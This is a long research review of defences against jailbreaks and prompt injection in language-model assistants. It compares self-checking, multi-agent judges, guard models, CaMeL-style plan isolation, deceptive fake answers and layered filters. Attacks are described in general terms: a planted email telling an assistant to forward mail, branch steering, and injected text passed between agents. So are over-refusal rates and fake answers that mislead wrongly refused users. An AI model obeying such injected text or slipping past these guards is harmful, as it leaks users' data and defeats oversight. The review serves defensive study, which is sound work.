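The table shows results with Llama-3-8B. StrongREJECT is a jailbreak test where lower scores are safer, and PHTest consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Partial refusals make up the rest of each PHTest result.

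| Defence | StrongREJECT score | PHTest: answered in full | PHTest: refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
| Self-examination | 0.030 | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.022 | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Self-reminder | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |

AegisLLM resisted jailbreaks about as well as Llama Guard 3 and refused fewer harmless prompts. However, the developers tuned AegisLLM's instructions on 50 examples from each of these two tests. The comparison would be fairer if they had also adjusted Llama Guard using the same examples, for instance by resetting its threshold.

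The system's ability to adapt quickly to new attacks may be more useful to an operator than its scores. Cai and colleagues picked the 15 attacks that worked best on the unprotected model and tuned the system on five examples from each of five attacks. It then refused 60.7% of harmful requests across all 15. Tuning on all 15 attacks raised this to 73.0%, while false refusals on PHTest rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. Even after this tuning, more than a quarter of the harmful requests still got through.

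### Models that check their own answers

In self-examination, a model reads a finished answer and judges whether it is harmful. Test results vary widely. Zeng and colleagues found that it lowered attack success only from 55.74% to 43.64%. In the AegisLLM test, it stopped jailbreaks well but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 defences on safety, usefulness and speed, using plainly worded requests. Self-evaluation had the highest combined score on Llama-3.1-8B, at 97.1, but the model scored 96.5 with no added defence. On Qwen3.5-4B, self-evaluation wasn't in the top three.

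SafeBehavior, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, is a more elaborate kind of self-checking, with three stages. First, the model summarises what the user seems to want, and refuses at once if the intent is clearly harmful. Otherwise it drafts an answer, summarises the draft's purpose and risks, and gives it a score $S$ from 0 (safe) to 1 (a severe violation). The system then acts on the score:

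$$\text{Output} = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & S > 1-\tau \\ \text{return the draft} & S < \tau \\ \text{revise the draft} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the default $\tau = 0.3$, the system refuses drafts that score above 0.7, returns those below 0.3 and revises the rest. In the third stage, the model rewrites the draft to remove whatever breaks the policy, keeping only what is clearly safe.

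The scoring instructions allow only five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so at the default setting a draft goes to revision only if it scores exactly 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report that changing $\tau$ hardly affects attack success and take this as a sign of robustness. But some of that stability comes from the five-value scale, because every $\tau$ above 0.25 and up to 0.5 divides the scores in the same way.

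SafeBehavior was tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with five attacks, ranging from optimised nonsense to nested fiction and requests disguised as policy files. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 16% to 84% of the time. With SafeBehavior, the success rate was zero for four attacks on both models, and 5% and 8% for the fifth, an automated method called Papillon. The seven rival defences were paraphrasing, perplexity filtering, retokenisation, SafeDecoding, self-reminders, self-examination and intention analysis, which has the model state the user's intention before answering. Each failed badly against at least one attack, though intention analysis stopped Papillon completely on Qwen. Against a further attack spread over several turns, the success rate was 14% with SafeBehavior and 72% to 96% with four rivals.

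These results are strong, but the comparison did not include AutoDefense or a guard model. The false positive rate of zero is also less impressive because it comes from 150 borderline requests, written by GPT-3, that the unprotected models never refused either. Self-reminders also blocked none of these requests, but in the AegisLLM test they led to outright refusals of 55.7% of harmless prompts, so SafeBehavior might do worse on a harder set too.

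Zhao and colleagues also tested each stage separately. On average, the first stage alone let through 6% of attacks and the second 3%, while the two together let through almost none. Revision alone let through 10%. Adding revision to the first two stages would therefore block few additional attacks. Revision is meant to save usable answers from refusal, but the researchers measured only attack success, so their results don't show how many answers it saved or how good those answers were.

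Peng and colleagues list SafeBehavior as a USENIX Security 2025 paper, but the September 2025 preprint names no venue. Because the attribution is uncertain, it is safer to treat the results as preprint results.

### One ambiguous request

One question in the AutoDefense tests asks which stocks to buy for maximum returns. GPT-3.5 named five large companies and said they had a history of strong performance. The test counts this answer as harmful, though many people would disagree.

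A single guard model would probably pass the answer unless its training covered financial advice, because nothing in the wording is alarming. If it did flag the answer, the system would block the whole answer.

Zeng and colleagues give an example in which AutoDefense, using LLaMA-2-13B, checked an answer about investing. The single agent briefly described the answer as helpful investment information and declared it valid. With three agents, the intention analyser produced a much longer analysis, which pointed out that the answer had no warning about risk and no advice on diversifying. The analysis also included the claim that giving investment advice without a licence is illegal. The judge declared the answer invalid, so the user would have received a refusal.

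SafeBehavior could produce a more useful result. Its first stage would probably rate the question safe or borderline and let the model draft the same list. If the draft scored 0.5, the model would rewrite it, perhaps dropping the company names and explaining how to spread risk. The user would get the original list if the draft scored 0.25 and a refusal if it scored 0.75, so the response depends heavily on one rough score.

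Longer deliberation doesn't always make the verdict stricter. Wit and Pang describe a question about which programming languages are common in malware. Setups with one, two and three agents all passed the answer as educational, while the model that supplied the reference labels called it harmful. More analysis can reveal considerations a quick check would miss, but someone still has to decide whether general facts about malware are allowed.

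### Different roles, different models or more computation?

All the agents in the main AutoDefense tests ran on the same model, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If a group of agents does better than a single check, the reason could be the division into roles, differences between the underlying models, or the extra text the group writes before deciding. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

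Much of the benefit seems to come from written analysis. Zeng and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 43.64% of the time against self-examination and 9.44% of the time against their own single agent, and they credited the difference to the step-by-step procedure. Using three agents lowered the rate by only another 1.5 percentage points. When they changed the jailbreak and the model under attack, the results for one and three agents were too close to tell apart.

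Even that small gain may come from extra computation rather than from the roles. On one graphics processor, the check took 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. Zeng and colleagues say the single agent was faster because it tended to skip reasoning steps, so the three agents did more computation. A fairer test would make the single agent write an equally long analysis, or take a vote among several of its attempts.

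The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents. With three agents, attack success ranged from 3.13% to 26.15% depending on the model, while going from one agent to three changed it by at most about 11 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues advise against using the Vicuna models as judges because their safety training is weak.

The best evidence for mixing models comes from adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent to a group running on LLaMA-2-7B. The share of harmless answers blocked fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, while attack success rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. Compared with the single agent, the mixed group blocked far fewer harmless answers at almost the same attack success rate, so the improvement was not just a shift in strictness. But Llama Guard is also specially trained for the task, so the gain may come from its expertise as much as from its being a different model. It also used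 the prompt analyser's guesses as input, which suggests that separate agent roles can help when they give another component information it would otherwise lack.

Better instructions can have a large effect even when the agents and model stay the same. In a separate test on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Cai and colleagues compared AegisLLM before and after automatic tuning of its instructions. With Llama-3-8B, the share of these questions it flagged rose from 74.0% to 97.9%, while the share of general-knowledge questions it wrongly flagged rose from 5.4% to 8.3%. An operator should probably try better instructions and a different model before adding more copies of the current one.

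### What coordination costs

AutoDefense adds its seven seconds after the answer is complete. SafeBehavior can be quick because it often stops an attack at the first stage. Zhao and colleagues found it among the fastest defences on several attacks, though it was slow on Qwen against one that uses long prompts. But these timings are for attacks. A harmless request normally goes through the first two stages, which adds model calls before the user sees anything. Mia and colleagues point out that such delays can recur at every step in systems that plan and use tools.

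Communication between models also gives attackers a new target. Mia and colleagues describe attacks that use repeated debate between models to amplify a jailbreak, and others that pass text through one model to mislead the model guarding it. Hiding the user's prompt from the AutoDefense agents helps, but the attacker can still influence the answer those agents read.

AutoDefense and SafeBehavior also check the model's reply to the user, but harm may occur elsewhere. When Mia and colleagues tested assistants with memory and tools, some defences blocked the unsafe final answer after the assistant's planning, stored memory or tool use had already become unsafe.

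## What can the system around the model prevent?

In the earlier example, an employee asks her assistant to summarise the morning's messages and reply to a supplier, but one message contains an instruction to forward her correspondence to an outside address. If every filter misses this instruction and the model tries to follow it, the damage depends on what the software around the model allows.

### Permissions and fixed rules

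Least privilege, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. An assistant that only summarises mail needs permission to read messages but not to send them. A fooled model can still write the command to forward her mail, but the mail software rejects it. This employee also wants a reply sent, so her assistant needs a narrower restriction than a ban on all sending.

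*Progent* (2025) offers a format for such rules. Each rule names a tool and states which arguments (the values the model fills in, such as a recipient) make a call acceptable or forbidden. Here, one rule could allow sending only to the supplier's address. A rule can also specify what to do when a call is blocked, such as asking the employee. The software only compares two addresses, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the hostile message was. But this rule doesn't check the body of the email, so if the supplier wrote the hostile message, the reply could still carry other people's correspondence to the permitted address.

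Someone also has to write the rules, and an assistant's tasks change often. Progent can have a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the task proceeds, but attackers can then try to fool that model too. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which assistants do office and banking work while attackers plant instructions in what they read. With a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

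This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The disguise meant for the rule-writing model probably also made the assistant less likely to obey, so the attack may have been a poor one. The testers work for a company that builds security tools, and their paper is not peer-reviewed. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

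Writing good rules gets harder as the number of tools grows. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark averaging 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Progent lost much of its usefulness on the new benchmark, which they attribute to the difficulty of setting accurate permissions for so many tools.

### Isolation and confirmation

Isolation limits what a compromised program can reach. Suppose the supplier attached a spreadsheet, and the assistant writes code to add up the figures. The operator can run that code in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains a copy of the file but no mailbox, passwords or network connection. Hostile content in the spreadsheet might still make the total wrong, but the code cannot reach other data or send anything out. If the code needs the internet, the operator can permit a short list of sites, although the code could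 leak data through any listed site that accepts uploads. A system called IsolateGPT separates applications from each other by running each one in its own environment.

Sandboxes are routine in ordinary software, but researchers studying AI agents have paid them little attention. Of the 85 papers in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, about four dealt mainly with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes, while two thirds dealt with attacks on what the model reads.

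Confirmation lets a person check an action before it happens. The mail software shows the employee the recipient and the text, then waits for her approval. She would probably notice an unfamiliar address, but she is less likely to if it is the fortieth request of the day, a problem that Narisetty and colleagues call approval fatigue. An attacker can also word a request so that she approves it. It seems better to let fixed rules handle routine messages and ask her only about unusual ones, such as the first email to a new address.

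### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The measures described so far restrict actions one at a time. A more ambitious goal is to keep hostile text from influencing the choice of actions at all.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted users' text into their own database commands, so attackers could type commands into web forms and the database would run them. Developers fixed this by setting the command's structure first, then inserting the user's text strictly as data. This works because database commands have a formal grammar, which ordinary language lacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues showing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes a model separate instructions from data.

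In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models instead. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request but never her messages. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
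3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary or a name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developers checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

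For the employee's request, a simplified plan might be:

```
messages = read_inbox("today")
summary  = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", messages)
reply    = ask_quarantined("Answer the supplier", messages)
send_email(contacts["supplier"], reply)
show_user(summary)
```

The hostile message reaches the quarantined model and may well manipulate its output. But the program has no line that forwards mail to an outside address, and nothing in the inbox can add one. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned steps the program takes but can't introduce new ones, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

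An attacker could still change the contents of the steps by fooling the quarantined model into copying confidential passages into `reply`, which the program then sends to the supplier. The labels let a policy block this email, because `reply` depends on all of the morning's messages and the supplier isn't permitted to read most of them. The policy would also block a harmless reply, because it would carry the same labels. A better plan would select the supplier's message by its sender and pass only that message to the quarantined model.

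### What the guarantee costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack within its stated scope succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

In a later test, the drawback was much larger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its policies on and off. They tried each of 16 tasks three times.

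| Planning model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Most of the protection came from the fixed plan. About two thirds of the attacks needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also stopped nearly half of the tasks the system could otherwise do. That trade-off might be acceptable for a bank account. The figures are rough because there were only 16 different tasks and some attack runs never finished. Garby and colleagues were also testing CaMeL against their own system.

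Policies block legitimate tasks because some tasks require acting on untrusted text. One user asks the assistant to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker has replaced the file, software that tracks only where data came from can't distinguish the fraudulent payment from the honest one. Another task says to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, the planning model handled this by writing a program with a branch for every tool, which again let whoever wrote the file choose the action. The employee would create the same problem by telling her assistant to do whatever the supplier asks.

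Randori, the rival system from Garby and colleagues, lets the planning model mark in advance which untrusted values the program may act on. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both involving a replaced payment file. Marking values in advance therefore recovers most of the lost usefulness but reopens the one gap that strict policies had closed.

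A plan written in advance also can't cover steps that nobody foresaw. The supplier might write that orders now go through a form on her website, and a program written before anyone read her message has no step for that. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. All 60 tasks in their benchmark require it, and CaMeL was severely less useful on them. AgentDojo therefore probably makes CaMeL look more practical than it would be in an office.

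Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder still, because the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and login page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) managed this with long plans, which averaged 41 tool calls compared with 5 in AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five plans works, and 28% on the first attempt.

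Another problem is that CaMeL may detect a forbidden step only after doing most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension converts the plan into a map of possible states, and software searches every path through it before any tool runs. For example, if a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, a plan without the approval step fails immediately, and the planning model receives the offending path to repair the plan. The search treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

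### Where the guarantee stops

An attacker who can't add steps may still influence which ones run. If the employee's plan includes alerting her manager when a message is urgent, any sender can trigger the alert. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, misleading elements on a web page sent the agent down a branch meant for another situation, such as one leading to a site the attacker controlled. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm what the first one detected, but neither check was reliable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds rules on the requests an agent sends to websites. These rules can distinguish between different operations on the same site. How to use them to check the meaning of free text inside a valid request remains an open question.

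CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialists, each protected by CaMeL. Suppose one agent reads the employee's mail and another sends it. The coordinator summarises the messages and passes the summary to the sending agent with the request "Send this to the supplier". The sending agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the hostile instruction in the summary and can add the forbidden email to its plan. The email can then leave the company even though every agent has followed its own plan correctly.

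Their remedy is to pass the actual content and recipient through a second channel that the planning model can't see. The instruction says only to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the second channel. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, with 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may only show that the benchmark's attacks are weak.

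On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The second channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. So models that plan better seem to lose less. But these tests didn't include any data policies, which lowered the success rate so much in the banking test.

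CaMeL's tracking also has faults. Garby and colleagues found that when a secret makes the program skip a step that would have changed a value, CaMeL can fail to label that value as secret, even though the unchanged value reveals the secret. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated other indirect leaks. Exploiting these flaws is much harder than writing "forward all mail", but they mean that "guaranteed" applies more to the design than to the actual program.

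Finally, CaMeL does not protect the text the employee reads. The hostile message could add to the summary a false claim that the supplier has changed banks, and she might then pay the wrong account herself. CaMeL's developers explicitly left this kind of harm out of scope.

### When the answer is the harm

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The harm is in the answer itself, so blocking emails, restricting tools, or sandboxing the chatbot would not prevent it. A confirmation prompt would not help, because the person approving the request is the attacker. CaMeL would not help either, because it treats the user's request as the trusted instruction and everything else as suspect.

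Permissions help with a chatbot only when the dangerous material is stored outside the model, as in the separate database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, the operator relies on the model's refusals, filters, and measures that make attacks slower or riskier for the attacker.

### Misleading an automated attacker

Refusals help programs that keep rewording a request until a model complies. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined searches that eventually got past an input filter. Only 12% had succeeded at the first step, but 36% had by the third and all had by the fifth.

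Their defence, ProAct, gives the program a false success instead. It works in three stages:

1. A judge model checks whether the protected model has refused. If it hasn't, the user gets the normal answer.
2. If it has, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a reply that looks like the forbidden answer but contains nothing usable, such as a meaningless string presented as encoded instructions.
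3. A third model rates how convincing the fake is and sends it back for revision until it passes or the attempts run out.

The attacking program has its own scoring function $S_j$, which returns 1 when it thinks an answer is harmful. If $S_g$ is the true verdict and $T(p)$ is the reply to prompt $p$, ProAct tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[S_j(T(p))\,(1-S_g(T(p)))\bigr]$$

which is the share of replies that the attacker counts as successes and that are in fact harmless. Once the program records a success, it stops searching.

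Zhao and Peng's team tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. ProAct cut the attack success rate below 5% in half of the 96 combinations. In the best case, the rate fell from 94% to zero. It was much less effective against X-Teaming, an attack that spreads the request over a conversation. On one test set, X-Teaming still succeeded 74% to 80% of the time against three of the smaller models.

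ProAct depends on another part of the system detecting the attack first. If the model complies on the first try and no filter flags the answer, ProAct never starts. Its advantage is that one detection anywhere in an attacker's search can end the search, while an ordinary filter has to catch every attempt. For example, adding ProAct to GPT-4.1-mini protected by AutoDefense, the group of agents that checks finished answers, cut X-Teaming's success rate from between 8% and 26% to at most 2%. Another attack, which works in single messages, still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

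The experiments also favoured the defence. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the attacks, judged their success and rated ProAct's fakes, so a fake that passed ProAct's check was likely to pass the attacker's. However, GPT-5 was nearly as easy to deceive in a separate check. The attackers also didn't know about ProAct. An attacker who did could keep searching after an apparent success, and a person who tried to use the fake instructions would soon find that they were nonsense.

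Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct causes no loss of usefulness, but they tested this with ordinary instructions, which a model has little reason to refuse. Any harm would fall on people whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses. A nurse asking about a fatal dose, for example, would get a convincing fake answer instead of a refusal, which is arguably worse. ProAct uses little computation, adding about 380 tokens to a harmless request, compared with more than 3,700 for AutoDefense.

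### Limits on accounts

An operator can also restrict the person instead of the request. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time, and a ban ends its access. Both reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks that planted instructions in coding tasks given to the older Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The last two figures are lower than the 38% and 99% expected if the attempts were independent, but an attacker with a hundred attempts was still about 13 times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one.

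Locking an account after three flagged attempts would have stopped 64% of the successful searches that Zhao and Peng's team examined, provided the attacker had no second account. Limits therefore work better when new accounts cost money or require proof of identity. They do little against an attacker who already has a working prompt. In the hostile email case, a limit can only interfere with practice runs on the attacker's own accounts.

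Tiered access gives different users different capabilities. It is most useful when the same request could be innocent or criminal. For example, someone who asks for help finding flaws in a server program might be defending the server or planning to break into it, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two. OpenAI uses tiered access with GPT-6 Astra, placing stricter limits on higher-risk accounts.

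Relaxing a filter for vetted security professionals can be worthwhile because it removes many needless refusals and lets through very few attacks. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, it blocks about 20 harmless requests for every hostile one it receives. Among vetted professionals, where the share might be 1 in 100,000, it blocks about 2,000.

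Those few could be serious, however, because they come with the model's full abilities, and a vetted account becomes worth stealing. Vetting also tends to favour people whose employers can vouch for them over independent researchers and students.

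## How well do combinations do when tested?

Most published tests measure one defence at a time, so there is little direct evidence on combinations. The most systematic comparison is CASCADE, in which Luo and Han tested filters and prompt changes alone, in groups at the same stage, and across stages. Their best combinations stopped far more attacks than any single defence, but most of these did somewhat worse than they would have if their layers had failed independently.

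### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers differ in how they count an attacker's repeated tries. Suppose testers make $N$ attempts at each harmful goal $d$ in a set $D$, the attack comes in $V$ variants, and $I(Q)$ is 1 if attempt $Q$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Luo and Han describe three common measures:

- The average rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, $\frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d,n} I(Q_{d,n})$.
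- The best-of-$N$ rate is the share of goals for which at least one of the $N$ attempts succeeds, $\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_n I(Q_{d,n})$.
- The any-variant rate is the share of goals for which at least one variant succeeds, $\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_v I(Q_{d,v})$.

Their own measure combines the last two and fixes the total number of queries:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{budget}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

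Each attack gets a budget of 5 to 80 queries per goal, depending on the kind of attack. The budget is split evenly among the attack's variants, so an attack with more variants gets fewer attempts with each. In a group of attacks with a budget of 36 queries, for example, an attack with three variants gets 12 attempts with each, and an attack with nine gets four.

The choice of measure can greatly change a result. One attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 12% of attempts, but with 15 attempts per goal it succeeded at least once for 44% of goals. If every attempt had had the same 12% chance, that figure would have been about 85%, so some goals must have been much easier than others. Weak models give harmful answers if a plain request is repeated enough times. Vicuna, an old open model, did so for 58% of goals within 5 tries and for 98% within 80. Rates from attacks with different budgets are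 therefore hard to compare, but CASCADE gives each attack the same budget with and without a defence.

### How CASCADE chose its combinations

Fifteen defences can form thousands of combinations, so Luo and Han narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five that represent the effective types. Two use text that software optimised on open models, one restricts how the model may word its answer, one buries the harmful request in a series of others (SequentialBreak), and one has another model rewrite and disguise the request (ReNeLLM).
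2. They measured how much each defence, and each combination within a stage, reduced the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. Among combinations of the same size, they kept the four that did the least damage.
3. They ran the five attacks against the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then chose the best options at each stage for security, usefulness or low memory use.
4. They combined these choices across stages, again dropped the ones that reduced usefulness most, and measured attack success and delay.

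The second step removed SmoothLLM and OpenAI's moderation filter before testing them against any attacks. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it would also exclude a high-overhead defence that works unusually well in combination.

To score a defence, Luo and Han take the percentage by which it reduces each attack's success rate and average over the attacks $A$:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\text{ASR}_a-\text{ASR}'_a}{\text{ASR}_a}$$

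Here $\text{ASR}'_a$ is the success rate with the defence in place. They measure usefulness with AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers, and corrects for length.

### Three recommended combinations

The best single defence was WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. When applied to the input, it cut attack success by 79.9% and usefulness by 9.6%. Self-reminders cut attack success by 18.1%, and two optimised safety suffixes each cut it by about 2%.

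Luo and Han recommend three combinations, for operators with different priorities. In each, any single guard can block the request or the answer. The last column gives the highest success rate of any attack on either model.

| Priority | Layers | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added parameters | Added delay | Best attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Input: Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard. Prompt: self-reminder. Output: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s | 7% |
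| Usefulness | Input: Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard. Output: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s | 20% |
| Low memory use | Input: Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s | 57% |

The security combination lowered the average attack success rate from about 96% to 2.5%. But its guard models together have more than five times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model on which Luo and Han measured the delay. A company that runs a small model on its own hardware might reasonably prefer to use the memory these guards need for a better model.

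The low-memory option adds Prompt Guard 2, which has only 86 million parameters, to WildGuard. This reduced attack success by about a third compared with WildGuard alone, with no further measured loss of usefulness. However, the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded for 43% of goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. The average of 86.7% makes this combination look safer than it is, because an attacker who finds out which attack works will use that one.

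Usefulness fell surprisingly little further as Luo and Han added guards. In the usefulness combination, the input pair alone reduced usefulness by 7.0% and the output pair alone by 7.4%. Together they reduced it by 7.8%, compared with the roughly 14% expected if they had flagged unrelated sets of harmless requests. The guards apparently flag many of the same ordinary requests, which is what an operator would want.

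### Do the gains multiply?

Llama Guard 3 cut attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8% when each checked outputs on its own. If they failed independently, using both would leave $0.330 \times 0.292 \approx 0.096$ of the original attack success rate, a cut of 90.4%. The table compares such predictions with what Luo and Han observed. The predictions are rough calculations from averages and do not come from their paper.

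| Combination | Predicted cut | Observed cut |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, then a self-reminder | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output | 97.1% | 94.6% |

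The gaps matter more when expressed as the share of attack success that remains. The output pair left 16.3% of the original success instead of 9.6%, and the full input-and-output combination left 5.4% instead of 2.9%, nearly twice as much.

Most of the output pair's shortfall comes from averaging over attacks of very different difficulty. SequentialBreak still succeeded for 97% of goals with Llama Guard 3 alone, 60% to 65% with WildGuard alone, and 55% to 56% with both. Multiplying separately for each attack and model and then averaging the results lowers the predicted cut to 83.6%, almost exactly the observed figure. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for software, though here the hard inputs are whole attacks. The close match is partly luck, because the pair did worse than multiplication predicts on the three easier attacks and better on the two harder ones.

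SequentialBreak also accounts for about two thirds of the attacks that got past the combined input and output guards. With only the two input guards, it succeeded for 19% of goals on Vicuna and 21% on GPT-3.5. Adding the two output guards changed these figures to 20% and 16%, even though the output guards alone had cut the attack's success by nearly half. For this attack, the output guards mostly caught attempts that the input guards had already stopped.

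In CASCADE, an attacker needs only one success in up to 80 tries, so a filter can block many tries and the attacker can still reach the goal. Prompt Guard 2 alone made no measurable difference to ReNeLLM's success rate, but adding it to WildGuard lowered that rate from 60% to 43% on Vicuna and from 72% to 57% on GPT-3.5, probably because it blocked some of the few tries that WildGuard had let through. If the guards' misses were independent from one try to the next, most combinations should therefore have done better than the multiplication predicts. Most did worse, which suggests that the guards tend to miss the same attempts.

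Layers can also interfere with each other. When Luo and Han added a self-reminder between two input guards and three output guards, the success rate of the SequentialBreak attack fell from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. But the success rate of another attack, ReNeLLM, rose from 1% to 5% on Vicuna and 7% on GPT-3.5. It rose by similar amounts with two output guards instead of three, so the increase may be a real effect. The reminder might make some harmful answers sound more responsible, so that the output guards pass them.

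However, differences of a few points may not reflect real differences between the defences. The input pair alone blocked one optimised attack completely, but with output guards added after it, the attack succeeded for 3% of goals. An output guard can't reverse a block, so something else must have varied between the runs.

### Newer models and harmless prompts

Luo and Han then tested the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, two small models from 2026, using 200 harmful goals that were mostly new. They also sent 250 questions from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. Without a defence, neither model refused any of these harmless questions.

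| Combination | Model | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Harmless XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Security | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Low memory use | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
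| Low memory use | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The results hold up well, and the 92.3% average cut understates how well the usefulness combination did on GPT-5.4-mini. One of the five attacks succeeded for only 4 of the 200 goals without a defence and for 1 with it. That counts as a cut of just 75%, which lowers the five-attack average by 5 points. The average success rate itself fell from 28.1% to 0.3%.

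On the Gemini model, some attacks succeeded more often than the average suggests. The security combination stopped four of the attacks completely, but SequentialBreak still succeeded for 16.5% of goals, compared with 13% against the smaller usefulness combination. ReNeLLM succeeded for 57% of goals against the low-memory combination.

The two measures of harm to ordinary users rank the combinations differently. The combination chosen for usefulness blocked 18 to 20 of the 250 XSTest prompts, while the low-memory one blocked only 3 but did worse on AlpacaEval. Luo and Han attribute the blocked prompts to extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card, and argue that the high AlpacaEval scores show little perceived harm. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so it can't show how well a combination would serve novelists or security researchers,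 who would probably notice a block rate of 8%.

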